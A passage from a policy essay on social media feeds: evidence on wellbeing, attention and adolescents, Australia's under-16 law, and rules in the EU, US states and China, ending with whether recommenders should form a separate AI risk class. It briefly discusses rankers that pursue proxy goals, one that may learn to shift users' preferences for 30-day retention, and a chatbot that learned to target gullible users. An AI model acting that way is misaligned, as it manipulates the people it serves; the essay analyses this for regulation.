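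Experiments give that argument some support, although they test apps as a whole. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studied about 2,000 smartphone users. People who could limit their own future screen time chose to do so and used their phones less. People who were paid to cut back still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Using an economic model of these results, the paper estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

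A month after the 2018 Facebook trial ended, people who had stayed off Facebook for four weeks reported using the app about 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 23%. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's own records, the reduction was only 8% and could have been due to chance. People may have overstated how much they had changed, though the estimate from this smaller group is also less precise.

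#### The ability to concentrate

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people for a month-long trial and used an app to block all internet access on the participants' phones for two weeks. Participants could still make calls, send texts and use the internet on computers. The researchers measured concentration with a computer task as well as with questions.

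Average phone use fell from over five hours a day to under three. People's sustained attention, mental health and wellbeing all improved, and the researchers compare the gain in attention to being ten years younger. Although 91% of people improved on at least one of the three measures, that figure is less impressive than it sounds because many would have done so by chance.

Many participants found the treatment hard to follow, and only about a quarter kept the block on for most of the two weeks. The block removed maps, news, email and games as well as social media. Participants spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people, which explained part of the benefit. The trial is good evidence that constant internet access can reduce concentration, but it doesn't show how much of that effect is due to feeds.

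Studies of short videos address the question more directly but have weaker designs. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short-form video more had poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer mental health (−0.21). Video use and attention therefore share about 14% of their variation (0.38 squared).

A correlation of that size is large for this field, but most of the studies measured video use and attention at the same time, so it may arise because people who already have trouble concentrating prefer short videos. Such comparisons can be misleading. In the 2018 Facebook data, the correlation between Facebook use and poor wellbeing implied an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, whereas the trial found 0.09. Dividing every correlation by three would not reliably correct the error, because in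 the 2020 data, estimates from similar methods were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### The dispute over adolescents

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. He says a childhood spent on phones deprives children of sleep and time with friends, makes it harder for them to concentrate, and leaves some addicted. Girls suffer more from social media, he argues, because they use it more and compare themselves with others more.

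According to Braghieri and colleagues, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. They calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. To get this figure, they assume that Facebook's effects stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up, and they call these assumptions strong.

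The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the link between digital technology use and adolescent wellbeing is much weaker than the public debate implies. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they analysed data on 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Eating potatoes had a similar negative association with wellbeing.

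Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024, adds that cause and effect may be reversed, because young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently. She says hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She worries that the focus on phones distracts from other causes of distress.

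Haidt and his colleagues reply first that broad averages dilute the harm. "Digital technology" in the 2019 analysis included watching television, and the sample included boys. In *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), Haidt, the psychologist Jean Twenge and others argued that the association is considerably stronger for girls and social media. This seems a fair criticism of the potato comparison, but a stronger correlation still doesn't show the direction of causation.

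Haidt also argues that experiments on individuals miss the main problem. A teenager who quits Instagram alone may feel excluded, but if everyone quit, they could spend time together. Allcott and Gentzkow's group agree that many people leaving at once could have a different effect. However, the best available evidence on whole communities comes from Facebook's arrival at colleges, where the effect was about the same size as in the trials with individuals. Braghieri and colleagues note that the depression estimates are similar, but warn that the populations and periods differ. If everyone joining had an effect many times larger than one person leaving, we would expect a bigger gap between the estimates.

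Another reply is that short trials measure people while they are going through withdrawal. The 2018 text messages don't support this, since the estimated benefit did not grow over four weeks and was, if anything, largest in the first week. But those estimates were imprecise, and the participants were adults.

The two sides may come closest to agreeing on age. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, followed more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both at around 19. Cunningham (2026), in *Young teens risk mental health harm after one year of social media*, reports on a more recent Australian study in which researchers found about 11 additional cases of high depressive symptoms for every 100 girls aged 12 to 13 who used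 social media for at least two hours a day.

That is more than five times the 2 cases per 100 that Braghieri and colleagues attribute to Facebook among students. Twelve-year-olds could be that much more vulnerable. Vijayakumar, one of the researchers, thinks they may be less able to cope with social comparison, cyberbullying and harmful content, according to EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents, landmark study reveals*. But nobody assigned the girls to their level of use, and those who spend hours a day on social media may differ from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

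The deactivation trials can't settle this because they included only adults. Orben co-leads a trial in Bradford, England, that is meant to fill this gap by restricting social media for whole school year groups. Friends cut back together, so the trial also tests Haidt's argument about quitting alone. So far, the evidence supports a small average harm to adults and perhaps a larger one to young women. It doesn't yet show whether the harm to girls of 12 or 13 is as serious as Haidt believes.

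### Early results from age limits

Haidt wants parents to withhold smartphones until age 14, schools to ban phones during the day, and governments to restrict social media. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Haidt predicts that children there will "get countless hours of their childhoods back to sleep, study, or socialize", as quoted by Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*

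Three months after it took effect, the law had made little difference. The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), compared 803 children aged 10 to 15 before and after the law began.

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
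| Agreed that children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Had a parent who didn't know they had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing and psychological distress did not change significantly. Most children (65.4%) said the law had no effect on them, while 19.9% said its effect was negative and 11.5% said it was positive. Some found it harder to talk to friends or follow group chats about sport and homework. Others felt relieved, including a child who said the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". Children also reported using messaging services and online games more often, much as adults replaced Instagram with other apps.

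A separate study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable at ages 12 to 13, fell slightly at 14 to 15 and rose among those over 16. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* that the Australian research suggests a simple ban is ineffective.

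These studies are better evidence about enforcement than about social media's effect on wellbeing. The most common reason children still had accounts was that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Even a real benefit would have been too small to detect, because the share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, the average for all children would rise by only 0.01. The smallest changes in average scores that the eSafety Commissioner found to be statistically significant were around 0.09. The studies also had no comparison group, and the surveys were done at different times of year. Children reported doing more homework after the law began, for example, but the first survey had run into the summer holidays.

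The law could eventually also provide some evidence about ranking. A 14-year-old without an account can still watch YouTube, as Geraghty and Goldstein point out, but YouTube can't use an account to personalise the feed. Children who keep watching this way still have most of the platform without part of its recommender. The evaluation has not yet reported on them separately.

Later reports may compare children who kept their accounts with children who lost them. That comparison will need care, because the platforms didn't remove accounts at random. More than a third of the children who still had accounts had listed their age as 16 or over, and children who do that may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their wellbeing.

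## Whether a separate class would change what is done

Australia's age limit depends on a user's age and whether they have an account, regardless of what kind of software orders the feed. Other rules have different triggers, such as a technique, a design feature, the size of the platform or the harm done. None of the main rules in force or before the courts in late 2026 depends on whether a recommender is an agent. A separate class of AI risk would still be useful if these triggers missed something important about recommenders.

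### Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" their services create, including through recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce any they find. The listed risks include harm to minors, elections and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

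Article 38 also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (automatically processing personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behaviour). A newest-first feed meets this requirement. A list of posts ranked by how long other people watched them would too, because the article restricts the data a recommender uses about a person but not the quantity it maximises.

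The European Commission has used the duty to assess risks against platforms that keep people scrolling. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists four addictive features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission says TikTok did not adequately assess how these could harm its users, including minors and vulnerable adults. IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains that the DSA doesn't directly ban addictive platforms but obliges companies to avoid systemic risks.

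TikTok already had screen-time and parental controls, but the Commission considered them too easy to dismiss or overlook. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* quotes the Commission's call for TikTok to change "the basic design of its service", such as by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. If the Commission confirms its findings, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of the global annual turnover of its owner, ByteDance, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* (2026). Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission turned to Meta in July.

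Three of TikTok's four features need no machine learning, which supports the view that feeds are mainly a problem of product design. But the Commission's request is vaguest about the fourth, the recommender. TikTok can turn infinite scroll off, but "adapting" a recommender could mean changing a weight, shortening the period over which it counts rewards, or training it on something other than watch time. The Commission would need a way to tell whether the adapted version was better.

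Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if this impairs their ability to make informed decisions and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Including effects helps anyone bringing a case against a feed, but they must still show that it uses one of the three techniques, and an ordinary feed that shows people videos they are likely to watch doesn't obviously do so.

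A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique, so it better fits a feed that exploits teenagers' weaker self-control. It does not cover other weaknesses such as gullibility, although the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to pick out gullible users.

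The European Parliament proposed something close to a separate class. Its June 2023 amendments to the AI Act would have listed as high-risk the recommenders that very large social media platforms use to suggest user-generated content. The Act adopted in 2024 has no such entry. The nearest one covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, which an ordinary feed isn't. Recital 118, part of the Act's preamble, suggests how lawmakers saw the overlap with the DSA, since it places AI systems embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's framework for managing risk. The Parliament's version didn't depend on agency, so it would have covered a simple frozen ranker on a very large platform but not a small platform's recommender, even one that planned weeks ahead.

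### New York and California

Two US states regulate what they call "addictive feeds", but neither definition mentions addiction. The New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* (2024) defines an addictive feed as one that uses any "information associated with the user", or with their device, to choose or order users' posts. It exempts search results, private messages, the next item in an existing series, and posts from accounts the user follows, if no other personal data affects their order. California's definition, in Public.law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, is nearly the same.

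These definitions classify feeds by the data they use rather than by what they maximise. The table applies New York's definition to four hypothetical feeds.

| Feed | Tuned for engagement | "Addictive feed" in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts the user follows | No | No |
| Posts ranked by how long this user will probably watch | Yes | Yes |
| The day's most-watched posts, identical for everybody | Yes | Probably not |
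| Posts ranked by how glad this user will probably be to have seen them | No | Yes |

The last feed is close to what some critics of engagement want platforms to build. It would face the same restrictions as the second because it also learns from the user's history.

A personalised feed remains legal for adults, and for minors whose parents agree. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1501* requires a company to use reasonable methods to establish that a user isn't a minor, or to get a parent's consent. California's SB 976 currently applies when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, companies must have reasonably determined that a user isn't a minor, according to Public.law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. Stanciuc reports that SB 976 also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day. In both states, whether the rules apply therefore depends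 mainly on personal data and age.

Two other New York texts define the problem differently. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520* defines "addictive feature" to include autoplay and infinite scroll as well as addictive feeds, so a platform with no personalised ranking can still have one. The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for All Act*, a bill that has not become law, bases its definition on any "regularly updated stream of algorithmic recommendations". That seems wide enough to include the list of most-watched posts.

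Both laws are in court. In California, an appeals court ruled that a company must be a party to the case itself to argue that the restrictions are unconstitutional as applied to its own feed, which led to Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). After Judge Davila's "mirror" ruling in August 2026, the companies appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports their challenge on behalf of teenagers. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's reply in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". The state's claim goes further than the experiments, none of which has isolated the effect of ranking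 on children's mental health.

New York finished its rules in July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027 unless a court stops them. Platforms must use outside services to check age, and one such service scans a user's face or looks up where else an email address has been used (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued on 23 November. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports its argument that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that adults who want to keep a personalised feed will have to give up some privacy. The privacy problem arises because the rules depend on a user's age, whereas a rule about what a company may train its ranker to maximise would not require anybody to prove their age.

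### Trials over addictive design

A negligence claim depends on how a company behaved and what harm followed, so a jury can decide one without classifying the software. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said her addiction to social media began in childhood. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Because Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's posts, the woman's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform, but the jury still found it negligent. The judge refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

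In a larger case, state attorneys general accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's summary of the suit. Trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later, before a verdict and without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. The judge approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

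Most of the terms concern the app around the feed. According to the privacy group EPIC, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can raise, and the app blocks them overnight by default. Meta says they will also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. These prompts resemble the notices Crook proposes, but they remind people of the time instead of telling them that a system is trying to extend their visit. Meta could easily test Crook's theory by varying the wording.

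Only one term of the settlement concerns the recommender. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised, and parents can make it the default, but Meta doesn't have to change what the personalised feed maximises. Meetali Jain, who runs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies on parents instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". A negotiated settlement can include terms that legislators couldn't impose. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports concerns that some of the Meta terms would not survive constitutional review if a law or a court order required them.

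### China

China's rules come closest to regulating what a recommender does as a learning system. The *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services*, in force since March 2022, cover online services in mainland China that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content. Article 8 requires companies to review their models and data regularly, and forbids models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let users turn recommendations off or choose a version that doesn't rely on their personal characteristics. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the regulator within 10 working days of launch.

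The use of a technique triggers these duties, and influence over the public triggers more. The ban on addictive models applies to a property of the model rather than its interface, so it could in principle cover a ranker with a harmful objective. In practice, it seems to leave companies considerable freedom. In 2023, after the provisions were in force, Kuaishou's researchers openly described a recommender trained to increase user retention and reported that the company had adopted it.

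### How AI risk lists treat recommenders

Lists of AI risks don't bind companies, but they influence what governments and funders pay attention to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. It concentrates on risks from the most capable of these. A system that only ranks items is outside its scope, however many people use it. The report discusses risks to human autonomy, including reliance on AI and companion chatbots, so it covers some chatbots that learn from their users' reactions but not the recommender feeds that did this before them.

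The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. It gathers risks from dozens of earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation and human-computer interaction. None of its subdomains is specific to recommenders. The harms attributed to feeds are spread among several, including loss of human agency, damage to the shared information environment and AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. This is reasonable for a database of harms, since a user whose autonomy suffers may not care what kind of system was responsible. But a researcher studying recommenders would have to search several subdomains.

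Surveys of catastrophic risk mostly use feeds as an illustration. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, has four categories: malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AI. Recommenders appear under rogue AI, as an example of a system that pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. The example is evidence of a general problem that could become catastrophic in more capable systems. The average effects on wellbeing found so far are too small to make a feed a catastrophe by itself.

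Russell is the best-known advocate of treating recommenders as an AI risk, but the taxonomy he wrote with the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives them no category of their own. *TASRA* (2023) sorts risks by who is responsible. One category covers AI that turns out worse than its makers expected. Another covers harm, such as mental illness, that the makers knowingly allow as a side effect of pursuing something like profit. Facebook's 2018 ranking change would have moved from the first category to the second when the company's researchers warned about outrage, although the software stayed the same.

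### A ranker trained on 30-day retention

Suppose a video platform replaces a myopic ranker, which predicts whether a user will watch the next video, with one trained to raise the chance that the user is still active 30 days later. The data and the app's appearance stay the same. But the change matters a great deal to Russell's argument, because only the new ranker can improve its results by giving up a view today to build a habit that keeps the user active next month.

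| Rule | Main trigger | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, risk assessment | Platform size, then risk of harm | A new assessment before launch, if the change is likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
| DSA, option without profiling | Platform size and use of profiling | None |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Technique or exploited vulnerability, with significant harm | None by itself |
| New York and California | Personal data and the user's age | None |
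| US negligence claims | Harm and lack of care | None until somebody is harmed, then possible evidence |
| Meta's settlement | The terms one company agreed to | None, unless it weakens an agreed protection |
| China's 2022 provisions | Use of algorithmic recommendation, and addiction | A review of the model, and perhaps an updated filing |

Only the DSA's risk assessment and the Chinese provisions are likely to require companies to do anything before launch, and both rely at first on the company's own judgement. The DSA requires an early assessment of new "functionalities", but a company could argue that a new training target is not a functionality, or that its impact isn't critical. Kuaishou's retention-trained system had too small an effect on app visits to alarm many compliance departments.

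Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. But the company could keep stating that the feed depends on a user's viewing history, likes and follows, which would be true of both rankers. A user or regulator who read this could not tell whether the ranker counts what happens in the next few minutes or over the next month.

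The Parliament's 2023 proposal might have worked better. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and keep technical documentation. A substantially modified system must be checked again for compliance with the Act. Replacing the training target would probably count as a substantial modification, unless the company had foreseen it in the original check. But for most entries on the high-risk list, the provider does the checking itself.

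### What a separate class would add

The most useful addition would be a test for preference shift. After 100,000 randomly chosen users had spent 30 days with the old ranker and another 100,000 with the new one, the company could show both groups the same test post, such as a gambling clip. A difference in clicks would then reflect a change in the users, not in what the ranker chose for them. If 6% of the old-ranker group clicked, groups of this size would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 6.3% in the new-ranker group.

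A ranker trained on retention keeps some people who would otherwise have left, so the users who remain in the two groups may differ even if nobody's tastes have changed. The company would therefore have to follow up the people who left, and it would need a survey to find out whether users welcomed the change. No existing rule clearly requires this experiment, but a company with 100 million users could run it on 0.2% of them.

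Access for researchers would add less in Europe than in the United States. Article 40 of the DSA already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, and the Commission can demand explanations of how a recommender works. In the US, Meta's settlement provides for five years of independent audits, with access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. But the auditor checks compliance with the agreed terms, and its recommendations don't bind Meta. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Even with full access to logs, researchers could not tell whether a ranker had learned to change people, because they would need to run different versions of it.

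The most immediate problem would be overlap. A very large platform in Europe would have to assess the same feed under both the DSA and the new rules, perhaps for different regulators, and would have an incentive to choose whichever assessment found fewer problems. That is a good reason to add a test to the DSA instead of creating another category.

The class would also be hard to define. If it covered only rankers trained on long-term rewards, a company could stay outside it by training its ranker on short-term rewards and using 30-day retention to decide which version to launch. Krueger and colleagues showed in simulation that this kind of selection can restore the incentive that short-term training was supposed to remove. But if the class covered every feed selected for retention, it would probably include most commercial feeds, along with shopping sites, games and chatbots. Companies also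 readily contest a label when liability seems to depend on it, as YouTube did in its defence in Los Angeles.

Another drawback is that a law about feeds that manipulate their users could encourage people to blame the AI system more, as people in Carro and Lagnado's experiment did when the system chose the means by itself. Lawmakers can limit this by placing every duty on the company, as all the rules in the table already do.

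A narrower duty would capture most of the benefit. A very large platform could have to notify its regulator whenever it changed the quantity it trains or selects a feed to optimise, or the period over which it optimises that quantity. It could also have to test whether the preferences of a sample of users had shifted, and keep the results for approved researchers. A change of objective would trigger the duty, so the duty could also cover a chatbot trained to bring people back, and nobody would need to decide whether either system is an agent. The threshold for notification would be difficult to set, because large platforms adjust their rankings all the time and a regulator notified of every changed weight would soon stop reading the notices.
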